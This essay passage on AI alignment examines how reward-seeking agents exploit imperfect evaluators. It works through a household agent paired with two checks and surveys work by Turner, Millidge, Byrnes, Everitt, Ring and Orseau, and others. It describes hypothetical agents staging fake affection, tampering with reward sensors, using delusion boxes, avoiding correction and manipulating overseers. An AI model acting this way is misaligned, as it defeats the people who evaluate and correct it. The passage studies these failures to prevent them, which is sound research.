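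Turner's case against such agents is that every realistic evaluator makes mistakes, and some plans score well because of those mistakes. An agent that wants the score has as much reason to find those plans as to find good ones, and the more widely it searches, the more of them it finds. The designer must therefore build an evaluator that is right about every plan the agent can come up with, including plans designed to deceive it. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an agent of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter. These figures are his personal estimates rather than test results.

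Turner sees the same problem with goals as simple as petting dogs or planting flowers, which suggests to him that the design is at fault. A household agent built to value something simpler than care, such as company at dinner, would also have this problem. He would rather build an agent that, like the first boy, cares about the thing itself.

He holds the same view of a pass-or-fail rule. He grants that if the score has a maximum, some good plans may reach it, but he thinks many bad plans reach it too.

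Turner concedes that an evaluator can't be fooled if it approves only a few plans written out in advance. Someone gave him the example of an evaluator that scores 1 for sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one particular way, and 0 for everything else. An agent that maximises this score will sit down and chew gum. His claim concerns cases where the designer wants a good plan that she couldn't have specified herself. The household designer could approve only three plans, say cooking supper, asking about the housemate's day and leaving her alone when she's tired. That would rule out the hired visitor, but the agent could never find its own way of earning the housemate's affection.

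Turner and those who share his view have also argued that one part of this kind of agent is trying to trick another, and that a reflective agent would give up the arrangement. One commenter offered AIXI as a counterexample. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every possible sequence of actions and picks the one with the highest expected external reward. No part of AIXI evaluates whether the reward could be mistaken, so by its own standards it would gain nothing from ceasing to pursue it. Turner's defender conceded the point for agents of this type.

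The household planner could likewise have no inner conflict when it hires the visitor, because its goal is for both checks to accept, and they do. The conflict is between the planner and its designer. So the counterexample defeats the hope that the agent would notice and fix the problem, but it does not count against the prediction that the agent will cheat.

### Two checks as one evaluator

Turner advises against rescuing such a design by adding more evaluators. The reason is easiest to see by writing the agreement rule as a formula. Let *a*(*s*) be 1 if the cue check accepts situation *s* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *b*(*s*) be the same for the concept check. The rule rewards the agent when

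*g*(*s*) = *a*(*s*) × *b*(*s*) = 1.

The planner needs only *g*. If a single check gave the same verdicts as the two checks, and every plan took the same effort as before, the planner would make the same choices. Two checks joined by "and" are therefore one evaluator with a more complicated boundary. Turner makes a similar point about rules that give the lowest possible score to any suspicious plan. To be safe, such a rule would have to recognise every bad plan, which is the original problem.

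This reasoning is correct, and any argument that a planner can fool every imperfect evaluator also applies to the pair. But the new boundary lies inside the old one, so adding the concept check can remove fakes and can't create any. In the earlier example, it raises the least effort needed for a fake from 2 to 3.5, or to 5 if no visitor could fool both checks. The formula for *g* doesn't include effort, so it can't show that this increase is worthless.

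Effort matters less for the planners that Turner has in mind, which are superintelligent or search through nearly every possible plan. He expects far less trouble from an agent with only a few simple actions. Steven Byrnes, whose brain theory inspired the pairing of cues with concepts, also limits the claim. He expects catastrophic failure mainly when people directly specify a simple evaluator, the evaluator judges plans only by their consequences, and the planner considers wildly unusual plans. The cue check is about as simple as an evaluator can be, and the agreement rule judges only the resulting situation. A designer who accepts Byrnes's conditions would therefore have to rely mostly on limiting the range of plans that the agent considers.

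A commenter on Turner's argument proposed a more elaborate version of the agreement rule. The designer would train many evaluators from different starting points or on different information, and the agent would look for plans that the evaluators rate highly on average, with little disagreement. The commenter expected this to work better with more evaluators and more variety among them, but suspected that a superintelligence could still exploit it.

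The reply was that none of the evaluators embodies the goal. The agent would still be trying to trick each of them, and each would still be trying not to be tricked. Another participant said that using several measures makes exploitation more complex but has its own drawbacks. The two answers are compatible, and the second fits the small benefit that Afrin and Shihab found with their panel of five AI judges.

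*Goodhart's Curse* suggests a more specific weakness in the proposal. It describes an AI designed to avoid options it is morally uncertain about, in the hope that it will be most uncertain where its values are wrong. A wide search would favour the exceptions, where the AI is confident and mistaken. Agreement among evaluators has the same weakness. An agent that seeks plans they all agree on will avoid plans that fool only some of them, but it has no reason to avoid one that fools them all, such as hiring the visitor who passes for an old friend.

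Turner thus firmly defends the first two claims, at least for capable agents with many options. His advice against adding evaluators sounds like the third claim, that a second check achieves nothing, but he gives it because the agent would still have the wrong goal. That could be true even if the second check usually stopped the agent from cheating.

### Millidge on search power and information

In August 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge made a related argument about reinforcement learning, the kind of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Turner sets training aside, so the two arguments cover different risks. Millidge's argument applies to the household agent if the designer uses the results of the two checks to train it.

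Millidge pictures the possible behaviours as a landscape in which training moves downhill towards more reward. The behaviour the designer wants sits in a shallow valley, and the exploit sits in a deeper one. Each patch is a wall around the shallow valley. He gives two reasons to expect the walls to fail. A complex task allows too many kinds of action for people to block every way out. Developers also keep making the search more powerful, so a wall that holds today may not hold next year. He compares this to water in a container under rising pressure.

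An obvious response is to strengthen the checks as fast as the agent improves. Millidge thinks this would help for some time, perhaps a good deal, because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. He expects it to fail eventually because the checks will have too little information to learn from. The agent can get as many verdicts from the checks as it has time for, but the checks can improve only with correctly labelled examples, and people have to label the hard cases.

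Suppose the household agent simulates 10,000 evenings and learns whether the checks accept each one, while the designer has time to label 200 evenings as real care or fake. A faster computer could raise the 10,000 to a million, but it wouldn't add to the 200 labels, which are the only information about whether the care is real. Each label may improve the checks more than a single verdict helps the agent, as Millidge acknowledges, so the ratio alone doesn't determine whether the agent will fool the checks.

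A second check doesn't remove this imbalance, but it may add different information. The cue check uses information about faces and voices that a designer or evolution built in, while the concept check uses what the agent has learned about people. Whether that is enough depends on how much search the agent can do, and Millidge's argument strictly applies only as search grows without limit.

He says this limit may be very far away, and he thinks current systems are nowhere near the best protection developers could achieve. In the OpenAI training incident that prompted his essay, he blames much of the damage on avoidable mistakes, including an impossible task and a verifier that couldn't detect that it was impossible.

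The agreement rule can make a task impossible, which leaves cheating as the only way to earn a reward. If nothing the agent does could make the exhausted housemate smile one evening, only a fake smile will earn the reward. With the concept check alone, the agent could have earned it honestly. Millidge proposes letting an agent report that a task is impossible, with evidence that a separate judge can check. The household agent could then report that the housemate was too tired to show affection, and the designer could leave that evening out of the agent's training.

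Millidge accepts the first claim about joint errors, and the second for a search of unlimited power, but rejects the third. He recommends using several verifiers with different training histories and blind spots, so that an exploit has to get past all of them, and adding further checks that don't fail in the same way. He aims to make cheating much harder than doing the task properly, though he doesn't expect to make it impossible.

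## The view that agreement makes honesty the cheapest option

Defenders of the agreement rule can accept that some situations, perhaps many, will always fool both checks. The rule still works if, for the designer's actual planner, each of these situations is harder to find or takes more effort than real care.

Part of the case depends on how real planners search. The household planner will consider perhaps a few dozen plans for the evening, mostly variations on things it has done or seen, rather than every possible one. A fake that needs an unusual idea may never be among them. This only helps if the easy fakes are also the unusual ones, and hiring a visitor is an easy fake that isn't very unusual.

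The pass-or-fail rule also helps, because the agent gains nothing from a performance that looks better than real care. The two checks also work very differently, so a trick that fools one wouldn't necessarily fool the other. If that holds, most fakes require two separate tricks, which the designer hopes will together take more effort than honesty.

### Scoring a plan against two concepts

Byrnes sketched a design of this kind in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021). He starts from the paperclip maximizer, a stock example of an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and tries to make it corrigible, meaning that it doesn't resist when people switch it off or change its goals. The AI scores each plan on how well it fits two concepts, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe" and "the humans will remain in control". It then combines the two scores and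 picks a plan that does well on both.

The first concept is about how things end up, but the second covers everything that happens along the way. If the AI took power from people now and gave it back much later, humans would end up in control but wouldn't have remained in control.

The household designer could use this idea. Her agreement rule applies only to the situation that a plan leads to, so a well-rehearsed visitor may pass. If the concept check applied to the whole plan, it would also cover the phone call, the fee and the coaching. The agent would then need a plan that doesn't look like staging at any step, which should be harder to devise.

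Byrnes's sketch differs from the agreement rule in that his two concepts stand for two different things the designer wants, whereas the household agent's checks both test for care. Both of his concepts are also learned, so neither has the protection of being fixed, as the smile detector is. He suggests combining the scores with a weighted average "or something more complicated". With a plain average, as with any sum of graded scores, many paperclips could make up for little human control, so he would need to require a minimum score on both.

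He doesn't know how well the AI's concepts would work in situations unlike those it learned from. The AI might notice when the associations that make up a concept stop going together, and then give the plan a lower score or ask a person, but he calls this a hard and open question. He also wouldn't bet his life that "the humans remain in control" is the right concept, even if the AI learned it properly. He expects that the AI wouldn't plan to delete its second goal, because that plan would score badly on human control, but it could still delete the goal by accident. The AI would also make fewer paperclips than one with no second goal, which he regards as unavoidable.

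A critic in the comments expects the combined score to have "undesirable maxima" and thinks an AI powerful enough to do anything important would search hard enough to reach them. Byrnes replied that he had meant to rebut the claim that the approach is doomed in principle, not to offer a plan that works. He added that he had become somewhat more sceptical of this line of research.

He repeated the sketch in *Reward Function Design* (2025), but his review of that year, *My AGI safety research*, lists "severe issues" with the broader plan of giving an AI good desires. The AI keeps learning and meeting new situations, and its concepts may extend in ways nobody intended.

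Byrnes also came to doubt the second concept. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he argues that people use an intuition of free will to tell advice from manipulation, as if a person's deepest wants had no outside causes. An AI that understood people well would know that even true information can change what they want, and it might find no clear line between advice and manipulation.

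The same problem could arise with the household agent. Suppose it makes itself indispensable and quietly discourages the housemate's other friendships until she is sincerely attached to it. It can do this without an actor or a false belief, and it isn't obvious whether the designer should count the result as care or as a joint error.

### When an error attracts the optimizer

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied which mistakes in a reward actually do damage. They analysed policy gradient training, the usual way to train language models with rewards. The model produces outputs, and training makes an output more likely if it earns more than the model's current average. In the simplest version of their theory, each output *y* has a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The logit changes at the rate

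π(*y*) × (*r*(*y*) − *V*),

where π(*y*) is the output's current probability, *r*(*y*) is its reward and *V* is the average reward. A wrongly rewarded output therefore attracts training only if it earns more than average and the model already produces it fairly often.

Suppose the household agent learns this way, and at the start it chooses an evening of real care with a probability of 10% and hires a visitor with a probability of 0.1%. Both earn a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. At first, the logit for real care rises 100 times as fast as the logit for hiring a visitor. By the time the agent earns a reward nearly every evening, neither option earns much more than the average reward, and the agent still hires a visitor less than 1% of the time. If the starting probabilities were swapped, it would learn to hire visitors instead.

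Shang and colleagues sort errors by their effect on the true reward:

| Error in the reward | Household example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong score that is below the starting average | A clumsy fake earns slightly too much, but less than a typical evening | Usually benign |
| A wrong score for something the agent almost never does | A hired visitor passes, but the agent hardly ever hires one | Benign |
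| A low score for a mediocre option that is more common than the best one | Polite small talk earns nothing | Can be beneficial |
| A bad option scores higher than the best one | A performance earns more than real care | Harmful, can cause reward hacking |
| A bad option that is more common than the best one earns a middling score | A recorded voice earns part of the reward | Harmful, can stall training |

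The first row has an exception for options that really are the best. If nobody cares about the agent more than the exhausted housemate working a double shift does, a rule that rejects her steers training away from what the designer wanted most.

For the second row, the researchers prove a limit on the damage. Let Δ be the largest error in the reward, *B* the greatest length of the vectors that describe the outputs, and *T* the training time. If the wrongly scored outputs together start with a probability of at most

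2ε / (Δ × exp(10*B*²*T*)),

then up to time *T*, training on the flawed reward and training on the true one produce models whose probabilities for any set of outputs differ by at most ε. This allowance shrinks quickly. With *B* equal to 1, each extra unit of training time divides it by about 22,000. A longer run may still be safe, but the proof soon stops guaranteeing it.

The third row is more surprising. Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre option can delay training for an arbitrarily long time if the best option starts out rare enough. In a demonstration, the best output earned 1, a mediocre one earned 0.8 and the rest earned −1. Training settled on the mediocre output and stalled. When the researchers cut that output's reward to −1, training went straight to the best one. A household agent rewarded for pleasant small talk could get stuck in the same way, and a second check that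 rejects small talk could help it reach friendship. The proof assumes that the outputs have nothing in common, so small talk might not delay training if it resembles friendship closely enough.

One of their experiments comes close to testing the agreement rule. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to write answers that met two constraints, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a full point only for meeting both. When the model started out much better at one constraint, the half points could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When it started out about equally good at each, both rewards tended to work. Exceptions included cases where the model learned both constraints from half points but failed with the all-or-nothing reward.

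The result suggests that an agent that earns half its reward for a smile might settle for producing smiles. But the constraints in the experiment were the goal itself, and a program could check whether they were met. The experiment shows that a joint reward can get a model to do two things, but it doesn't show that the reward makes either of them hard to fake.

Predicting which flawed rewards will do harm is difficult in practice. The team trained four language models with 13 different reward models, and used another reward model to stand in for the truth. Standard accuracy scores poorly predicted which reward models would produce the most improvement. Ignoring errors on answers that scored below the model's average usually improved the predictions, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to errors on improbable answers didn't consistently help.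 A designer who knew her checks' errors would still have to run the agent to find out which errors it exploits.

The theory also covers only a simplified model with a single prompt, and it concerns training, which strengthens what an agent already tends to do. The rarity of fakes protects the designer much less against a planner that can work out how to produce one. Still, the work gives defenders of the agreement rule a precise example of a point they need, which is that an optimizer won't necessarily exploit an error just because it exists.

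### The comparison with people

Human behavior seems to offer some support for this view. Many people could afford paid admirers, but most of them still look for real friends. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes lists the intuition that treating other people as a resource to exploit is a weird anomaly. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like AGI* (2023), he argues that someone who loves the moon wouldn't talk himself into believing that a paper circle is the moon, because by his present values that belief would get him no closer to the moon.

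He also points out that many people avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. These cases show that people can turn down an easy reward, but they don't show that faking takes too much effort. The drug may be easy to get, but people refuse it because it conflicts with their learned values, even though it would satisfy their innate reward system. A household planner that aims only to pass the two checks has no such values.

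The comparison has other limits. People are weak planners, and a staged friendship takes imagination, money and a good memory for the story. Friends also notice lies, and hired companions may quit. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes worries that some human decency depends on such checks from other people. When he feels tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. A far more capable AI might find lies that nobody could catch. But Byrnes also takes pride in being honest, even when the other person wouldn't much mind the lie. He concludes that some such motives could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in the right kind of setup.

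People mostly don't live in staged affection, but they often accept smaller substitutes when these are easy to get. Powerful people keep flatterers around them. Byrnes thinks that people imagine others' approval perhaps 10,000 times a day, to get a faint version of the pleasure that real approval would bring. A commenter on the moon example thinks this sort of self-deception happens all the time. Someone who calls their cowardice a love of peace will judge any change by that same standard and so see no reason to change.

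### What has to rise with capability

The main objection to the argument that honesty takes the least effort is that its advantage shrinks as planners improve. Whether it does depends on which parts of the work get faster. In the earlier example, honesty took 4 hours and separate tricks took 5. Suppose honesty requires 3 hours with the housemate, which better planning can't shorten, and 1 hour of planning, while the tricks require 1 hour of unavoidable work and 4 of planning. If the agent learns to plan *k* times as fast, honesty takes 3 + 1/*k* hours and the tricks take 1 + 4/*k*. The two are equal when *k* is 1.5. An agent that plans twice as fast needs 3.5 hours to be honest and 3 to use the tricks.

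To keep honesty easier than faking, the designer has to make the concept check better at recognising staged care at least as fast as the planner gets better at staging it. The cue check is fixed, so it doesn't get harder to fool as the agent improves. Once the agent can produce a convincing voice or smile with almost no effort, fooling both checks takes little more effort than fooling the concept check alone.

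It also has to cover longer plans. Byrnes imagines an AI that has a goal for the future and also wants to follow social norms. It might obey every norm while slowly changing the norms to suit its goal. The household agent could similarly spend two years getting the housemate used to saying affectionate things on request. Byrnes thinks this problem could be solved in principle, because the AI's desire to follow norms could also apply to the long-term effects of its actions, and so count against the whole pattern of behaviour. But he accepts that the problem could occur in practice if the designer balances the two motives badly.

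A designer can also make the agent lose something if its faking is discovered. If the housemate would withdraw her goodwill on finding out about a fake, the agent has to add the chance of discovery multiplied by that loss to the effort of faking. To deter the agent that plans twice as fast, this product must exceed the half-hour gap. If the loss is worth 20 hours of effort, a chance of discovery above 2.5% is enough. If better hiding lowers the chance to 0.5%, the loss has to be worth more than 100 hours. If it is certain that nobody will ever find out, no loss would deter the agent.

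## The view that the planner should not be searching against the checks

An agent that wanted its housemate to care about it would gain nothing from a fake, even one that nobody could ever discover. Turner and those who share his view conclude that the designer's mistake is to build a planner whose goal is to make the checks accept. Adding a second check or making fakes harder to produce does not correct this mistake.

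In Turner's story of a mother and her son, "value-child" is the boy who cares about working hard and behaving well, and "evaluation-child" is the boy who cares about his mother's evaluation.

### One morning at school

Turner follows value-child through his first morning at school with his new values. Some friends come over and start talking about Fortnite, a video game. Value-child then makes a decision, mostly without noticing:

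1. He predicts how his first class, maths, will go, and expects to be daydreaming about the game.
2. He cares about working hard, so the prospect of learning little makes him uncomfortable.
3. He works out why he expects to daydream. The cause is the conversation he is having now.
4. He looks for a way out, tells another boy that he wants to talk about a maths problem, and walks off.

He compares possible futures only by how much work he will do in them, and never asks which plan he or anyone else would rate most highly.

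Evaluation-child might spend the same morning differently. He thinks of three plans: staying with his friends, talking about maths, and helping the gym teacher put out the mats. He imagines how his mother would rate each plan for hard work and for good behaviour, and adds the two ratings. Suppose staying with his friends gets 2 + 4, talking about maths gets 5 + 4, and helping the gym teacher gets 3 + 7, because his mother's crush on the teacher inflates the 7. He goes to the gym because that plan has the highest total.

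Both boys might choose maths on another day, but the deeper difference between them is how they respond to a mistaken estimate. If value-child discovers that he overestimates how much he learns with a certain friend, he corrects the estimate because he wants to learn. Evaluation-child wants his mother to rate his choices highly, so he goes to the gym more often if he discovers that she overrates it.

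A household agent built like value-child would still need a way to tell whether people care about it, and it could use both checks for that. But if it knew that a visitor would come for the money, it would have no reason to hire her, even if her visit would pass both checks.

### Judging the plan now or the evening later

A designer who can't build value-child might get part of the benefit by changing when the concept check applies. Suppose winning real affection would take 10 hours this month, and the reward is worth more than that effort. The agent considers hiring and coaching a visitor, which would take 3.5 hours. It would then spend 2 hours dwelling on her kindness and keeping its mind off the fee, until it believed she was a friend.

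If both checks evaluate the evening itself, this plan works. The visitor smiles, so the cue check accepts. By then the agent believes she came out of friendship, so the concept check accepts too. The planner chooses this plan because it takes 5.5 hours instead of 10.

If the concept check evaluates the plan before the agent acts, it uses what the agent knows now, including that the plan involves a fee, some coaching and a period of deliberate forgetting. "This person cares about me" doesn't apply to someone who comes for the money, even though the agent will later think it does. The plan would take 5.5 hours and gain nothing, so the agent does the 10 hours of honest work.

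Scoring whole plans, as Byrnes suggests, widens what the concept check looks at. The timing of the check matters separately, because it determines whether the check uses the agent's current beliefs or the beliefs it has after persuading itself.

The cue check can't evaluate a plan in advance as the concept check can, because it responds only to sensory input. A designer could instead apply the concept check to the plan now and the cue check to the evening itself. The visitor would still satisfy the cue check if she came, but the agent would never hire her because the concept check would reject the plan.

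In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish between changing the function that computes a reward and changing the information that function receives. An agent that broadens its concept of care to include paid visits is doing the first, and one that stages a smile is doing something close to the second. For the first problem, they analyse an agent that scores simulated futures with its current reward function rather than the one it would have in those futures.

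Their example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user corrects it if the agent walks past. The agent can also step on tiles that reverse the reward for rocks or for diamonds. Three agents handle this differently:

- A standard agent, which maximises whatever reward it will receive, uses the tiles to make both objects pay and collects both.
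- An agent that judges by its current function, and plans for the fact that the function may change, leaves the tiles alone. It also avoids the user, so that nobody corrects it, and collects rocks.
- An agent that judges by its current function, and plans as if the function will never change, has no reason to avoid the user. The user corrects it and it collects diamonds.

A household agent that judged by its present values could have a reason to avoid its designer whenever she was about to correct its idea of care. The third agent doesn't have this problem, but only because it plans on an assumption that may be false.

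These results require that the reward function itself doesn't affect the world and that rewards depend only on the state of the world. Everitt and colleagues also set aside plans that exploit a flaw in a reward function without interfering with the function or its inputs.

### Agents that control what they see

The delusion box gives the clearest picture of an agent that judges later. Ring and Orseau (2011) define it in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* as any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. At each step the agent chooses an action in the world and a program for the box. The program transforms the observation the world produces, and the agent sees only the result. Ring and Orseau ask which of four idealised agents, all modelled on AIXI, would use such a box.

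An agent that maximises reward would use it. Let *p* be the agent's confidence that the box exists, and let *r* be the average reward it expects without using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least *p*, because if the box exists the agent can set its reward to 1 permanently. Not using it is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*). The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

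*p* > 1 / (2 − *r*).

If honest behavior earns an average reward of 0.5, 67% confidence is enough for the agent to switch. If it earns 0.9, the agent needs 91%. A higher reward for honest behavior therefore delays the switch but doesn't prevent it.

The second agent has a fixed goal that doesn't depend on a later verdict. But the goal is defined by the agent's observations, so it programs the box to show it the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. Fixing the standard in advance doesn't help if the standard covers only what the agent will see. A household agent with this box could show itself a smiling face and a convincing story of friendship, and both checks would pass.

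The third agent wants to predict its inputs correctly, so it feeds itself predictable inputs. Only the fourth agent, which wants to learn about its environment, avoids relying on the box, because it can't learn much about the world from a program it wrote itself.

Ring and Orseau present these results more as "statements" with "arguments" than as theorems. They also assume that the box works perfectly and takes no effort to use, whereas defenders of the agreement rule rely on such deception taking effort. The results show what such agents want, but leave open whether a real agent could get it.

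Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an "observation-utility maximizer", which applies its own utility function directly to each possible future. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast it with a reward-maximising agent, which predicts its reward signal and so has an incentive to seize the source of that signal. They explain that Dewey's agent uses its current utility function to score any future in which that function is altered, so it finds no benefit in altering it. They remark that a reward-maximising agent works against every patch, whereas with Dewey's design the problem "vanishes".

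Dewey's agent can consider its past actions as well as its observations. This matters for the household agent because a history that includes a phone call to an agency and a payment looks different from an image of a smiling visitor.

The difficulty returns when the agent is unsure what is valuable and has to learn it. Dewey's value learner scores an action *a* as

Σₕ P(*h* | *a*) Σᵤ P(*u* | *h*) *u*(*h*),

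where *h* is a possible history and *u* a possible utility function. The term P(*u* | *h*) is what the agent would believe about its values after that history. *Value learners & wireheading* motivates this with a drone that is delivering a sandwich and could go to the customer's home or workplace. The drone should plan to judge its delivery by whatever it learns about where the customer wants the sandwich. But an agent that can influence what it learns may prefer a future in which it comes to believe that something easy is valuable.

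### Keeping the evidence honest

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives an example of this. A chess-playing agent believes there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. The agent can also alter its reward sensor.

If the agent loses deliberately and fixes the sensor at 1, the evidence it then receives rules out the possibility that losing is bad. It becomes certain that losing is good, and the plan is worth 1 under that later belief. The neutral position is worth 0, so the agent chooses to lose and convinces itself that its designers wanted it to.

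Everitt and Hutter prevent this by restricting which actions the agent may consider. For each situation *s* that an action could produce, the agent makes two predictions:

- B(*r* | *s*) is the probability that it will observe reward *r*.
- C(*r* | *s*) is the probability, given its current beliefs about what is valuable, that *s* really is worth *r*.

The agent may take the action only if the two probabilities are equal for every reward and every situation that the action might produce. In the chess example, the altered sensor is certain to report 1, but the agent thinks there is only a one-third chance that losing is worth 1, so it may not take the action.

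They prove that for any permitted action, the agent's score reduces to

V(*a*) = Σₛ,ᵤ B(*s* | *a*) C(*u*) *u*(*s*).

The calculation no longer uses the observed reward, and the agent judges situations by its current beliefs about value. Losing is now worth ⅓ − ⅔ = −⅓, so the agent prefers the neutral position. It can still learn from rewards after they arrive, but it can't base its choice of action on which way it expects the evidence to shift its beliefs. As Everitt and Hutter put it, deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't tell you that there is milk in it, but seeing the milk should.

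They also ran a small simulation with five states of the world and a sensor that could be honest, reversed, stuck at the lowest reward or stuck at the highest. The ordinary agent always chose the sensor stuck at the highest reward. Under most settings of the simulation, the restricted agent had only honest sensors to choose from.

Suppose the two checks act as the household agent's sensor for care. The agent expects them to accept a well-rehearsed visitor 99% of the time, but thinks there is only a 5% chance that she cares about it. The predictions don't match, so it may not hire her. This demands more of the agent's knowledge than the agreement rule, under which the agent only has to predict whether both checks will accept.

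Unfortunately, the same restriction would rule out an evening with the exhausted housemate, because the agent is almost sure both that she cares and that the cue check will reject her. The proof assumes that the two predictions match whenever nobody has interfered with the sensor, so it doesn't cover this case. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether a rough match would be enough.

The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and it requires that at least one action satisfy the restriction. The result that the agent also learns the right values assumes that its sensor goes wrong only if the agent deliberately tampers with it. The proof shows that the agent has no incentive to deceive itself, but it could still do so by accident or be deceived by someone else. The designer must also supply suitable initial beliefs about value, which is hard.

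The restriction does nothing if the designer defines value by the checks' result. The visitor passes both checks, so by that definition she is worth the full reward, and there is no mismatch between the result and her value.

### Searching less

Another way to stop a planner from exploiting its checks is to limit how hard it searches. Jessica Taylor's proposed quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that the designer trusts, such as the evenings a decent person in the agent's place might plan. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the AI safety institute where Taylor worked, explains that a quantilizer ranks these actions by score and picks at random from, say, the top 10% instead of taking the single best.

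Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, explains why this is safer. An agent that draws from the top fraction *q* of the trusted distribution is at most 1/*q* times as likely to choose any given action as one that draws from the whole distribution, so its expected harm is also at most 1/*q* times as high.

Suppose one trusted evening in 1,000 is a fake, and that the fakes score higher than everything else:

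| How the agent chooses | Chance of a fake |
|---|---|
| At random from all the evenings | 0.1% |
| At random from the top 10% | 1% |
| At random from the top 1% | 10% |
| The highest-scoring evening | 100% |

These limits hold even if the designer doesn't know which evenings are fakes. But the agent makes this choice every day, so a 1% chance of a fake each evening becomes about a 97% chance of at least one within a year. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers also do badly in repeated games.

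Turner asks how anyone would choose the trusted distribution and the cut-off. One answer is to use ordinary human plans for the distribution and set the cut-off by how well the designer knows what she values. Carey's version of Taylor's guarantee shows how this could work. If the score overstates the true value by at most *k* on average across the trusted distribution, and never understates it, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least its average score minus *k*/*q*.

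Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, so that the top fraction *q* has an average score of 10 − 5*q*. The guaranteed value is

10 − 5*q* − *k*/*q*,

which is highest when *q* is √(*k*/5). The designer labels 200 randomly chosen evenings and finds no fakes. She can then be 95% confident that fakes make up less than about 1.5% of them. If fakes are the only errors, and each overstates its value by at most 10 points, *k* is at most 0.15. The best cut-off is the top 17%, with a guaranteed value of about 8.3. If she insisted on the top 1%, the guaranteed value would fall below zero. With 20,000 labels and still no fakes, she could use the top 1.7% and guarantee about 9.8. She needs 100 times as many labels to make the search ten times as selective.

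Other formal results support this link between knowledge and search. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses an agent that picks at random among states whose observed reward, from 0 to 1, is above a threshold. In its simplest setting, the best threshold is 1 minus the square root of the share of states with a false reward, so the agent should be less selective when more rewards are false. If 1% are false, the best threshold is 0.9. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when training penalises a language model for moving away from its original behaviour, the result falls further short of the ideal as the error in the reward grows and as the penalty weakens. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) suggests treating doubtful scores pessimistically when a system picks the best of many answers.

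Carey's results were less clear. He gave agents a misleading score in three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing pinball. In all three, quantilizers did better than agents that maximised the misleading score. But to justify their extra complexity, they also had to beat plain imitation of the human players, and only the most selective quantilizer clearly did, in the hopping task. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

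The guarantee also weakens if the score can understate value and the designer knows only the average error, because underestimates of quiet, tired affection could then cancel out overestimates of fakes. Building a quantilizer is also difficult, and a writer at the research group Forethought calls how to train one an open problem.

### Fooling an agent that judges in advance

Evaluation-child already judges plans in advance by imagining his mother's reaction before he acts, so judging in advance doesn't turn him into value-child. He leaves her judgement as it is and looks for plans she would misjudge.

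The household planner can do the same with its concept check. Suppose the check has learned that anyone who visits without payment is a friend. The agent could set up a club whose members visit lonely households out of duty. It wouldn't have to pay anyone or forget anything, and the concept check would accept the plan as it stands today.

| Plan | If both checks judge the evening | If the concept check judges the plan first |
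|---|---|---|
| Hire a visitor, then forget the fee | Both accept | Rejects |
| Stretch the concept until paid visits count | Both accept | Rejects |
| Set up the club | Both accept | Accepts |
| Invite a charming swindler whom the agent believes to be sincere | Both accept | Accepts |

Judging plans in advance prevents the agent from relying on its own later confusion, but the agent still needs a concept that is accurate for the plans it is considering now. Turner's doubts about secure evaluators, and about adding more of them, apply here too.

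The swindler would fool value-child too. In one critic's example, value-child reads some popular neuroscience, concludes that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and asks a friend to operate. Turner agreed that value-child could make this kind of fatal mistake. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* makes a similar point about agents that value states of the world instead of observations. They need an accurate picture of the world, and a mistake like taking a pistol for a hair dryer is a more immediate danger than self-deception.

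Value-child isn't looking for these mistakes, so a swindler would have to find a household agent like him, whereas an agent that wants its plans to pass the checks would look for a swindler itself. This advantage is large in a household where few people try to deceive the agent, but much smaller where other people profit from doing so.

An agent with the right kind of goal might also manipulate the person it learns from. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an observation-utility agent that learns its values from humans could be motivated to drug them to make its job easier. The household agent could do something milder, such as gradually persuading its designer that polite company is all she ever meant by care.

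### Getting the right values into the agent

The most practical difficulty is that nobody knows how to train value-child reliably. One critic of Turner imagines an "almost-value-child" who values challenging work instead of hard work, so he enrols in harder and harder courses and his grades fall. The critic argues that this error arises the same way as an error in an evaluator. If a designer mistakes pictures of diamonds for real ones and rewards an agent for producing them, the agent may learn to want the pictures.

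Turner replies that values don't have to be perfect. A person can love their mother for years even though the feeling varies and has no exact definition, whereas one bad plan with a wildly inflated score is enough to ruin a planner that seeks high scores. This argument is persuasive for small variations in strength or timing, but it doesn't apply to the case of the pictures, where the agent sincerely and competently pursues the wrong thing. Like the critic's almost-value-child, that agent isn't trying to fool anyone.

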